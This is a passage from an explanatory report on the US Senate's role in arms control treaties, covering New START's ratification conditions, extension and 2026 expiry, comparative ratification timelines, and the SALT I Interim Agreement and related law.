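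New START did not limit the development or production of warheads, and the committee called its own inquiry into the subject "an unusual departure". The Senate still made the spending plan part of its consent. One condition gave the President 60 days, if Congress provided less money than planned, to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should remain in the treaty. Two more conditions, from amendments by Kyl, required the President to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the country's nuclear bombers, submarines and land missiles, and to seek full funding for two new weapons facilities. None of these conditions required Congress to spend the money or the President to leave the treaty.

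### Assurances on missile defence

The dispute over missile defence that had helped to stop START II resumed in 2010. The new treaty's preamble acknowledged a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia announced that it might withdraw if American defences threatened its nuclear forces. The only binding restriction was a narrow ban on converting launchers for long-range missiles to hold defensive interceptors, or the reverse. Some Republicans feared that Russia would use the preamble to demand further limits.

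Senator John Barrasso tried in committee to strike the disputed words from the preamble, and John McCain tried again on the floor. Both failed, because Russia would have had to agree to any change in the text. The administration and the Senate dealt with the concern in other ways:

- Obama sent the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, a letter of assurance on 18 December.
- The Senate required the President to certify, and to tell Russia, that the United States would keep developing and deploying missile defences, including every phase of a system planned for Europe.
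- The Senate attached an understanding that any further limit on missile defence under the treaty would need its consent.

Another condition required the President to consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee before the joint US–Russian commission overseeing the treaty considered certain new measures. The consultation would address whether those measures amounted to an amendment. Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* called these and related terms "extraordinary" restrictions on presidential power and expressed surprise that the White House had accepted them.

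The terms did not change the treaty's text, so the two legislatures approved the same agreement, which had not happened with START II. The two houses of the Russian parliament voted on 25 and 26 January 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016).

It is hard to tell how many votes the concessions won. Kyl and McCain, who bargained hardest, both voted against the treaty even after the Senate accepted their amendments. Corker voted for it, and told the Senate that both the treaty and what the government had done because of it were in the national interest. The concessions probably made it easier for other senators to vote yes. Military support also helped. Several Republicans announced their support on 21 December, the day Defense Secretary Robert Gates publicly urged the Senate to approve the treaty that week.

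### Voting after the election

In the elections of 2 November 2010, Republicans won control of the House and gained six Senate seats. The old Congress returned for a lame-duck session before the new one sat in January. On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty in that session.

Obama could wait for the new Senate or try to win without Kyl. Waiting would have meant finding more Republican votes and having the committee report the treaty again. The administration and its allies estimated a delay of six to 12 months or more, during which the United States would still have had no inspectors in Russia. Obama went ahead, although he needed at least nine Republicans to reach 67 votes and few had declared their support.

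Spalding and Leutheuser (2010), in *Treaty Ratification During Lame Duck Sessions*, made the constitutional case against a lame-duck vote for the Heritage Foundation. The Twentieth Amendment, adopted in 1933, had shortened the gap between an election and the new Congress, partly because its supporters doubted the legitimacy of laws passed by members whom voters had replaced. Spalding and Leutheuser checked 34 major treaties since 1940 and found that the Senate had approved none of them in a lame-duck session. But this showed only that such a vote was unusual. The amendment left outgoing senators in office, with their full powers, until January.

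Other Republicans objected that the Senate was rushing. McConnell said it should not decide such a matter under the pressure of a deadline. Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, said the full Senate had taken more than a year over earlier treaties of this importance. That was not true of the INF Treaty, which the Senate approved 100 days faster than New START. Enzi's complaint about access to information was stronger, because the administration had given senators only summaries of the negotiating record, while senators in 1988 had received the full record.

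Some opponents also tried to use up the time. Jim DeMint of South Carolina threatened to have the whole treaty read aloud and said he wanted to "run out the clock". Republican leaders did not demand the reading. According to Roll Call (2010), the treaty gained the votes needed for approval after Republicans dropped their threats to block it over the session's timing.

### The Senate's declaration on future agreements

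The Senate also used its resolution of ratification to claim a role in later agreements. The resolution, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), declares that further arms reduction agreements "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power ...", and so only with the Senate's consent, if they oblige the United States "to reduce or limit" its armed forces or armaments "in any militarily significant manner".

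The declaration applies to agreements with any country, covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, and includes caps on forces as well as cuts. But the word "obligating" limits it to binding agreements, so it does not cover political commitments. To fall under the declaration, an agreement must also restrict American forces or weapons to a militarily significant degree. The Senate did not define that degree or name anyone to judge it.

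The declaration does not bind a President. The Senate's resolution distinguishes conditions, which "shall be binding upon the President", from declarations, which "express the intent of the Senate". Only the declarations are non-binding, although Roll Call described the whole resolution that way. The Senate cannot change federal law on its own, and a federal statute lets Congress authorise arms limits by ordinary legislation. A President who used that route would break no law by ignoring the declaration, but senators who saw it as a warning could retaliate over funding, nominations or the next treaty.

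### Why the 2021 extension needed no vote

New START was due to expire in February 2021, but the treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin used it. Biden did not need the Senate's consent again because the Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty in 2010.

The Senate had declared in 2010 that it expected the President to consult it before extending or withdrawing from the treaty, but it did not ask for a vote. It did want a vote on any agreement that materially changed either side's obligations, including the timetable for carrying them out. The extension kept the same limits in place for longer, under a procedure already in the treaty. START II had no clause for extending its deadline.

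The extension clause could be used only once, so to prolong the treaty beyond 5 February 2026, the two governments would have had to amend it with the Senate's consent.

### The Russian offer and the American refusal

The treaty was already working poorly by then. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine among his reasons. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and relied on satellites and other intelligence to monitor Russian forces.

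On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) advised that a non-binding commitment of this kind "may not require Senate action". Its shortened quotation of the 2010 declaration left out "obligating", the word that best explains why the Senate may not need to act.

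American experts disagreed about whether to accept. Opponents argued that the limits would stop the United States from deploying more warheads in response to China's growing arsenal, and that one informal year might lead to another. Supporters replied that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States, which could use the year to prepare while Russia stayed within the limits. At a Senate hearing two days before the treaty expired, the former chief negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, saw "no downside" to another year. Admiral Charles Richard, a former commander of US nuclear forces, would not recommend one without verification (Salem, 2026, *Senate panel witnesses oppose New START extension*).

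President Trump first called Putin's proposal a "good idea" but never formally replied to it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports of discussions between the two sides in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month arrangement. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one.

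Trump could probably have accepted the offer without a Senate vote, so the two-thirds rule does not explain this outcome. His administration wanted an agreement that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Either government could stop observing them at any time, and neither could inspect the other.

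When the treaty expired in February 2026, the Senate also lost the annual reports on Russian compliance that it had required as a condition of its consent in 2010. That requirement lapsed with the treaty, according to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*. A political commitment would not have restored it unless Congress had also passed new reporting rules.

### Successor talks in late 2026

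The United States wants three-way talks with Russia and China, but China has refused to join. In February China's disarmament ambassador said that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. Trump had told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials continued to call for talks that included China. Russia also demands that future talks take account of British and French nuclear weapons. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for negotiations to resume urgently, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

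Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised in a joint declaration to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on arms limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

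Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient". The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had been holding formal discussions on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. In December 2026 Kimball reported that the United States had still not begun arms control negotiations with either Russia or China.

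## How long the Senate stage has taken across US arms treaties

New START spent just over seven months before the Senate, the INF Treaty four months and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty 14 years. New START's wait was the most typical of the three. Of 14 major arms treaties the United States has signed since 1963, the Senate approved 12, rejected one and never voted on another. Half of them received Senate consent within about nine months of submission. Three of the 14 never entered into force.

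### Which treaties count

These figures cover treaties that needed Senate consent under Article II and limited weapons or forces the United States had, or nuclear tests it was conducting, when it signed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions count as one. The figures exclude protocols to other treaties, rules on the conduct of war, agreements on arms exports, and bans on things the United States was not doing or had already given up, such as placing nuclear weapons on the seabed or making biological weapons.

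The approval rate depends on which treaties are counted. Including the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention would raise it, since the Senate approved all three without conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Including the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for weapons exports, would lower it, because the Senate has never voted on that treaty. The Obama administration signed it in 2013 and submitted it in December 2016.

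The last three columns give each interval in months.

| Treaty | Signed | Submitted | Senate vote | In force | Signature to submission | Submission to vote | Vote to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 5 Aug 1963 | 8 Aug 1963 | 24 Sep 1963, 80–19 | 10 Oct 1963 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-Proliferation | 1 Jul 1968 | 9 Jul 1968 | 13 Mar 1969, 83–15 | 5 Mar 1970 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
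| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 26 May 1972 | 13 Jun 1972 | 3 Aug 1972, 88–2 | 3 Oct 1972 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Threshold Test Ban | 3 Jul 1974 | 29 Jul 1976 | 25 Sep 1990, 98–0 | 11 Dec 1990 | 24.9 | 169.9 | 2.5 |
| SALT II | 18 Jun 1979 | 25 Jun 1979 | None | Never | 0.2 | Unfinished after 255.6 | Not reached |
| INF | 8 Dec 1987 | 25 Jan 1988 | 27 May 1988, 93–5 | 1 Jun 1988 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
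| Conventional Forces in Europe | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Jul 1991 | 25 Nov 1991, 90–4 | 9 Nov 1992 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| START I | 31 Jul 1991 | 25 Nov 1991 | 1 Oct 1992, 93–6 | 5 Dec 1994 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 26.1 |
| Open Skies | 24 Mar 1992 | 12 Aug 1992 | 6 Aug 1993, no roll call | 1 Jan 2002 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 100.9 |
| START II | 3 Jan 1993 | 15 Jan 1993 | 26 Jan 1996, 87–4 | Never | 0.4 | 36.3 | Unfinished after 76.6 |
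| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 23 Nov 1993 | 24 Apr 1997, 74–26 | 29 Apr 1997 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0.2 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 24 Sep 1996 | 23 Sep 1997 | 13 Oct 1999, 48–51 | Never | 12.0 | 24.6 | Not reached |
| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 20 Jun 2002 | 6 Mar 2003, 95–0 | 1 Jun 2003 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 13 May 2010 | 22 Dec 2010, 71–26 | 5 Feb 2011 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

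The Moscow Treaty is formally the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A footnote in the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study lists the Senate votes as 81–15 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 83–17 for the ABM Treaty, but both figures appear to be misprints.

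### The typical wait

The median is the middle value when the waits are listed by length. Calculating it only from treaties that completed a stage makes the process look faster than it is, because it leaves out those that got stuck. An unfinished wait can be included if it is already longer than the median, even though its final length is unknown. This applies to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has waited for the Senate's consent since 1997. It also applies to SALT II, which waited 21 years before the Senate sent it back to the President, and to START II, which waited more than six years after the Senate's vote before Russia abandoned it.

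| Interval | Median, finished waits only | Median, with unfinished waits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature to submission | 1.4 months | 1.4 months | 3 days to 25 months |
| Submission to Senate consent | 8.3 months | 9.4 months | 47 days to more than 28 years |
| Senate consent to entry into force | 2.5 months | 2.7 months | 5 days to 8 years, or never |
| Signature to entry into force | 20 months | 32 months | 66 days to 16 years, or never |

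The unfinished waits barely change the median for any single stage, but they add a year to the median for the whole process, because the three stalled treaties stalled at different stages and the whole-process median includes all three. The 32-month figure is imprecise. It is the midpoint between the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, at 24 months, and START I, at 40, and with only 14 treaties, adding or removing one would move it by several months.

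The Senate stage was slowest in the 1990s. The Senate took two to three and a half years to vote on each of START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The two treaties signed since then took seven and nine months, so the stage has not steadily slowed.

### The treaties left without a vote

In 2015 opponents of the Iran nuclear deal argued that Congress had often rejected or altered international agreements. One analyst counted 22 treaties that it had voted down and 108 that it had blocked by not voting. In a Congressional Research Service paper, *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, Woolf (2015) pointed out that many of these concerned commerce. She counted about 20 arms control agreements signed by the United States in the previous 60 years that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate had rejected one, the Comprehensive Test Ban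 Treaty. It had not voted on three others at times when it would probably have rejected them: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, SALT II and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Senate later approved two of those three, so the lack of a vote usually meant delay. Negotiators reopened only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Woolf may also overstate the opposition to that treaty, since several senators who doubted its value in 1977 still expected to vote for it.

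SALT II is the only one of the three treaties that never got a vote in the full Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it in November 1979 with two reservations and 18 other statements and understandings. Critics disliked its terms and pointed to the continuing growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and it probably lacked the support of two-thirds of the Senate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it. The treaty remained with the Senate until October 2000, although people often say that Carter withdrew it.

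The two countries nevertheless kept to most of SALT II's limits for several years. Reagan had opposed the treaty, but according to the Congressional Research Service, many members of Congress urged him to respect it, and this helped shape his 1982 promise of restraint. Woolf dates the end of this policy to 1985, when the treaty would have expired, although Reagan did not formally give up the limits until May 1986. SALT II therefore restrained both sides for about as long as it would have if it had entered into force, although neither had a legal duty to comply.

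The Chemical Weapons Convention had a better outcome. President Clinton submitted it in November 1993, and senators held hearings on it between 1994 and 1996. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996, but supporters were unsure they had enough votes and postponed it until after the presidential election. The delay did not reopen the negotiations. The convention forbade reservations to its main text, so the Senate attached nearly 30 conditions on how the United States would carry it out. The Senate also declared that American negotiators should not accept such a ban again.

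The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Enough other countries had ratified the convention for it to enter into force on 29 April whether or not the United States joined. That deadline put pressure on the Senate, much as the Moscow summit had in 1988.

### What slows a treaty down

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) covers a much larger set of treaties, with 352 that the United States had signed, that involved three or more states, and that required the Senate's consent. Presidents submitted 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to approve a treaty. About a quarter of the signed treaties never completed the process.

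Their explanation is that a treaty takes time that politicians could use for other work. The Senate has little floor time that it can allocate freely, and a few opponents can use up much of it even if they cannot defeat the treaty. Treaties seldom win votes at home, so leaders may prefer to pass a domestic bill. Senator Richard Lugar similarly complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties were reluctant to force votes on treaties because the debates would displace more popular business.

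This theory predicts that a President whose party is strong in Congress will submit treaties more slowly, because they take up Senate time that he has a better chance of using to pass domestic laws. If votes were the only obstacle, a stronger party should lead him to submit treaties sooner.

To test this, Kelley and Pevehouse used survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes and can include unfinished cases. They modelled the President's decision to submit a treaty separately from the Senate's decision to consent.

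- A larger share of seats for the President's party went with slower submission. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, added about 25 per cent to the expected wait.
- The Senate approved treaties about 40 per cent more slowly outside presidential election years, when it has more chance of passing domestic laws.
- Treaties that required new domestic legislation also took about 40 per cent longer to win consent.
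- A more conservative chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee slowed both stages.

The study's percentages are more useful than its estimates in years, which are for a hypothetical human rights treaty under a Republican President. Human rights treaties stayed in the Senate far longer than any other kind. For that hypothetical treaty, each 40 per cent delay in the list equals six extra years, three times the average Senate wait.

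The results apply only partly to arms treaties. The study excluded agreements between two states, such as the INF Treaty and START I. It did include some arms control treaties among more than two states, and in the main model their waits did not clearly differ from those of environmental treaties. Presidents have also submitted the 14 major arms treaties much faster, after an average of five months, so competing priorities seem to matter less at that stage. The election calendar doesn't explain much either. The Senate approved four of its 12 arms treaties in presidential election years, when chance would predict three.

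Competition for floor time helps explain why the Threshold Test Ban Treaty stalled under Carter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Foreign Relations Committee agreed to report the treaty in 1977 but held it back, partly so that it would not reach the Senate calendar before the Panama Canal treaties.

The three slow treaties of the 1990s also give some support to the finding about chairmen, since all three spent time in a committee led by Jesse Helms, who became chairman in 1995. But he was not responsible for all of the delay. START II had to wait for START I to enter into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had already spent more than a year in a Senate with a Democratic majority.

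Other research focuses on party politics. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) used estimates of senators' ideological positions and historical evidence to study opposition to New START, and concluded that polarisation and electoral politics explained it better than ideology alone. *Ratification Premium* examines whether hawkish Presidents get arms treaties approved more easily, and argues that dovish ones must offer senators more to win the necessary votes. In 2010, for example, Obama promised money for the nuclear weapons complex.

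The recorded votes on the 14 treaties are consistent with this argument. An average of five senators voted against each treaty under Republican Presidents, compared with 25 under Democratic Presidents. Some of this gap is due to differences between the treaties. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for example, required more of the United States than the Moscow Treaty, which did not require the destruction of any missiles or warheads. Still, Democratic Presidents have usually had fewer votes to spare.

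### Whether the Senate is the bottleneck

The 11 treaties that entered into force took a combined total of about 40 years to do so after signature. Most of that time (55 per cent) passed between submission to the Senate and the Senate's vote. Another 33 per cent came after the vote and 12 per cent before submission.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty accounts for most of the Senate's share of the time. Without it, the Senate's share falls to 34 per cent and the share after the vote rises to 55 per cent. Much of the time after the vote comes from the Open Skies Treaty, which entered into force more than eight years after the Senate voted, once Russia and Belarus had ratified it. Without both treaties, the Senate's share is 51 per cent.

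These percentages measure where a treaty waited, which is not always where the delay began. Reagan wanted new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before it took effect. START I was before the Senate when the Soviet Union dissolved, and the United States then had to negotiate a protocol with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan so that they could take the Soviet Union's place. The five countries signed it in May 1992, almost six months after President George H. W. Bush had submitted the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty and protocol that October by 93 votes to 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992).

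A fairer estimate counts only the final 89-day review for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and only the period after the protocol for START I, which lowers the Senate's share of the 40 years to about 20 per cent. Attributing all of Carter's presidency to the Senate as well, although he shared responsibility for the delay, raises the share to about 30 per cent. Both figures still include ordinary hearings as delay.

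Floor debate takes up very little of the time a treaty spends in the Senate. Most of that time is hearings, bargaining and inactivity. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START to the Floor!* (2010) lists nine days on the floor for the INF Treaty, four for START I, and two each for START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Moscow Treaty.

The main delays to treaties that eventually took effect have therefore come from outside the Senate. The Senate has mattered more for blocking treaties that a large minority opposed. Its vote stopped US ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Expected opposition in the Senate probably influenced Carter's decision to postpone SALT II, and it kept Clinton from submitting the agreements that START II needed to enter into force.

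### The treaties missing from the record

The Senate approved 12 of 14 treaties, but that 86 per cent rate is not a reliable estimate of any new arms treaty's chances, because Presidents choose which treaties to sign and submit. They have good reason to hold back a treaty they expect to lose, because endorsing one that then stalls can damage a President's reputation, and opponents may use it to distract from his other plans.

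Senators can exert this pressure before a treaty reaches them. In 1995, when Clinton wanted to submit the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, Helms and 26 co-sponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to. Those 27 senators were too few to defeat the convention in a full Senate, but the United States has still not ratified it. In arms control, Clinton withheld the 1997 agreements on START II and missile defence. The Senate never voted on them, so they do not appear in the record as a defeat. Counting that package and the Arms Trade Treaty as failures would reduce the approval rate from 86 to 75 per cent.

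Treaties that the United States never signed, such as the conventions banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, are also missing because the Senate had nothing to vote on. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, an earlier draft of the study by Kelley and Pevehouse, cites research showing that the United States had ratified only 34 of 76 treaties that were open to all states and concluded between 1990 and 2005. That figure covers many subjects besides arms, but it shows how much the American record depends on whether the count includes all treaties that governments conclude or only those the United States signs.

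Presidents can also avoid the Senate by reducing weapons without a treaty. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases and eliminate many of them. Gorbachev responded with similar steps in October. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush did not consult the Senate or tell it in advance. His son George W. Bush first intended to reduce long-range nuclear forces in the same way, and agreed to the Moscow Treaty only because Russia insisted on a formal document. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) found that in his first three years, Obama used treaties far less often than earlier Presidents but made executive agreements at a similar rate.

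But a President may avoid the Senate for reasons other than fear of losing. In 1990 the State Department was inclined to treat the settlement that ended the Allied powers' remaining rights in Germany as an executive agreement. Senate leaders insisted on a treaty, and the Senate approved it 98 to 0 within two weeks of receiving it. Presidents have used executive agreements for modest measures that the Senate would probably have approved, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Senate's record would look better if Presidents had submitted more agreements like these.

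Selection therefore distorts the approval rate in both directions, and the treaty record alone cannot show which effect is larger. Kelley and Pevehouse checked for the problem by estimating how quickly a President would submit each treaty and adding that estimate to their model of the Senate stage. The addition made no significant difference. But their check used general conditions, such as party strength and approval ratings, and included only treaties that the United States had signed, so it could not detect cases where a President privately counted 34 opponents and decided not to sign, or asked the other government for a promise instead of a treaty.

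## The SALT I Interim Agreement, approved by ordinary majorities

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, to the Senate for its consent. He sent the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, to both houses of Congress, where it needed only ordinary majorities. No other major arms limit between the two countries has taken that route.

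The Interim Agreement barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and from converting launchers for light or older missiles to hold heavy ones (text reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Each country could keep the submarine launchers it was already operating or building, but could add others only by replacing older launchers. Both could still modernise their missiles, according to the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*. Each relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance.

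### Why only one of the two was a treaty

In a letter to Nixon on 10 June 1972, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended approving the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which both houses pass and the President signs like an ordinary law (State Department, 1972). His reason was that the agreement was "limited in scope and time", a way to hold down launcher numbers until the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, had no end date (*Nixon and Arms Control*, University of Virginia Press).

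A short duration does not exempt an agreement from Article II, and later Presidents sent fixed-term treaties, including New START, to the Senate. Nixon could not easily have bypassed Congress, because a 1961 statute required either a treaty or new legislation before the United States accepted a binding limit on its weapons. A joint resolution met that requirement.

The two agreements depended on each other politically, and the Interim Agreement could enter into force only if the ABM Treaty did. In the House debate, Representative John Ashbrook quoted the Foreign Affairs Committee's view that "an understanding of both is essential", but the House voted only on the Interim Agreement.

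### Two timetables

Nixon sent both agreements to Congress on 13 June, according to the Nixon Library's *June 13 1972*. The Foreign Relations Committee approved both unanimously on 21 July, according to SRMSC, a website on the history of a missile-defence base in North Dakota.

| Stage in 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 13 June, to the Senate | 13 June, to both houses |
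| First House vote | None | 18 August, 330–7 |
| Senate votes | 3 August, consent by 88–2 | 14 September, Jackson amendment adopted 56–35 |
| House vote on the Senate's amendment | None | 25 September, 308–4 |
| Entry into force | 3 October | 3 October |
| Submission to final vote in Congress | 51 days | 104 days |

The House figures come from Voteview's *Vote 566* and *Vote 594*, and the Senate's vote on the amendment from its *Vote 824*. Nixon signed the joint resolution on 30 September and accepted the agreement for the United States in his *Letter to Chairman Nikolai V. Podgorny of the Soviet Union* (1972), dated 2 October.

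Approval by ordinary majorities in both houses took twice as long as the treaty route, despite the lower threshold. Much of the difference came from a Senate argument over an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State. According to a transcript in the Ford Library, the Senate's Republican leader, Hugh Scott, said during the debate that there was "still a blockage on the time agreement". He meant that senators had not agreed when to stop debating and vote. The Senate then changed the resolution, so the House had to vote again.

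*The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, reports that only two senators opposed the SALT I agreements. The Interim Agreement would almost certainly have won two-thirds of the Senate as a treaty, so its approval does not show that a joint resolution can get an agreement approved when a third of the senators oppose it.

### What Jackson obtained

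Jackson objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Senate* (1972), put the totals at 2,130 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The administration replied that the United States led in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology. Jackson did not think a lead in technology would last, and wanted equal numbers in the next agreement.

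On 3 August, the day the Senate approved the ABM Treaty, he proposed his own version of the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In it, he favoured numerical equality in any later treaty and warned that Soviet steps endangering American nuclear forces could justify ending the agreement, even if the agreement permitted those steps.

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He asked how Americans would feel if Moscow attached reservations to a document that both leaders had signed. Kissinger told him the White House was neutral, but that was doubtful. The New York Times had reported that the White House apparently supported Jackson, and by 11 August the Sun was describing open support for his demand for equal numbers. According to the Sun, the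 administration gave its support after Jackson dropped the threat to end the agreement.

The final amendment "urges and requests" the President to seek a treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. It did not alter the Interim Agreement, and the request did not bind Nixon, but 35 senators voted against it.

Jackson gave equality several meanings during the debate. On 3 August he spoke of equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. Later that month he wanted launcher counts to reflect throw weight, the load a missile can carry to its target. In September he included bombers. Krepon saw the amendment as a way for Jackson to gain leverage over the next negotiation and become the judge of its result. The amendment had some effect on the next talks. In early 1974 Nixon assured Jackson in his *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry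 Jackson* that he had told the US delegation to pay particular attention to numerical levels and throw weight. Jackson later judged that SALT II failed his test.

The amendment also asked for the next agreement to be a "treaty", although Congress approved the Interim Agreement itself by ordinary majorities. President Carter submitted SALT II as a treaty in 1979, which meant that 34 senators could block it.

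### The statute on arms limits

The 1961 rule is now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It bars any action under a statute if that action would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its forces or weapons to a "militarily significant" degree, except under the President's treaty power or through "further affirmative legislation by the Congress".

The Senate later borrowed much of this wording for its 2010 declaration on New START. Neither the statute nor the declaration covers political commitments, however many weapons they affect. For example, when the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before SALT II was ready, each government separately announced that it would keep to the limits for the time being. The Carter administration treated these announcements as statements of policy that did not need another vote in Congress.

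The statute covers caps, so the Interim Agreement counted as a limit even though it did not require the United States to destroy any missiles. By contrast, an agreement to share data or notify the other side of a missile test does not normally reduce or limit anything, even if it is binding.

The limit must fall on the armed forces or armaments "of the United States". A restriction on what private companies may sell abroad, for example, does not easily fit those words. The section does not define "armaments". Nearby section 2576 lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that Congress did not consider every militarily useful technology an armament. This is only an inference, because section 2576 serves a different purpose. It covers information that agencies must give the Secretary of State.

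Congress added the requirement of military significance in 1994. The earlier wording covered any obligation to disarm, reduce or limit, so the Interim Agreement faced a stricter rule in 1972 than an agreement would today. Like the 2010 declaration, the section does not define military significance. A freeze on the country's main nuclear missiles would plainly qualify, but retiring a few obsolete weapons might not. In practice, the executive branch first judges whether an agreement qualifies, and Congress can dispute that judgement.

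The statute's opening words leave a further uncertainty, because they cover action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". A President who relied only on his constitutional powers could argue that he was not acting under an Act. The wording before 1994, "any other law", gave that argument less support. But the first exception concerns the treaty power, which also comes from the Constitution, and Congress would not have needed to mention it if the prohibition covered only statutory powers. The argument would also let a President avoid having to meet either exception whenever he chose.

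"Further affirmative legislation" appears to mean a new law that authorises the limit. Neither Congress's silence nor an older statute giving the President general authority to negotiate would be enough. Congress can vote after the President signs the agreement, as it did in 1972, but must do so before the agreement binds the United States.

The section sets no rule for when a President should choose legislation over a treaty. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, advised in April 1988 that neither this statute nor the Constitution determined the choice. He added that, with one exception, all significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The Senate's 2010 declaration omits the option of legislation, which the statute includes.

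### The Justice Department's opinion of 1996

In 1996 Congress considered a provision that would have barred any substantive change to the ABM Treaty without the Senate's consent. The legal adviser to the National Security Council asked whether the Constitution already reserved such changes to the Senate. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) concluded that it did not, and that Congress could authorise the President to change a treaty, including an arms treaty, through an executive agreement.

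The Department began by distinguishing the force a treaty can have as law inside the United States from the obligations it creates to other countries. The Supreme Court has long held that a later statute can override a treaty as domestic law, but such a statute does not release the United States from those obligations. The parties can change them by agreement, however, and under international law it does not matter which branch of the American government approved the change.

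That left the question of who could agree to the change for the United States. The Department answered that the President's power over foreign affairs is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. It argued that Congress could add authority of its own, because the Constitution lets it declare war and provide for the common defence. Congress has also made peace by legislation. In 1921, after the Senate had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, Congress passed a joint resolution authorising the President to end the war with Germany.

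The rest of the argument relied on past practice. Congress authorised agreements on foreign loans in 1790 and on international mail in 1792. The United States annexed Texas and Hawaii without Article II treaties. The opinion also listed three military or political agreements since 1970 that Congress had approved by legislation: the Interim Agreement, a 1975 arrangement for an American early-warning system in the Sinai, and a 1981 protocol on a peacekeeping force there.

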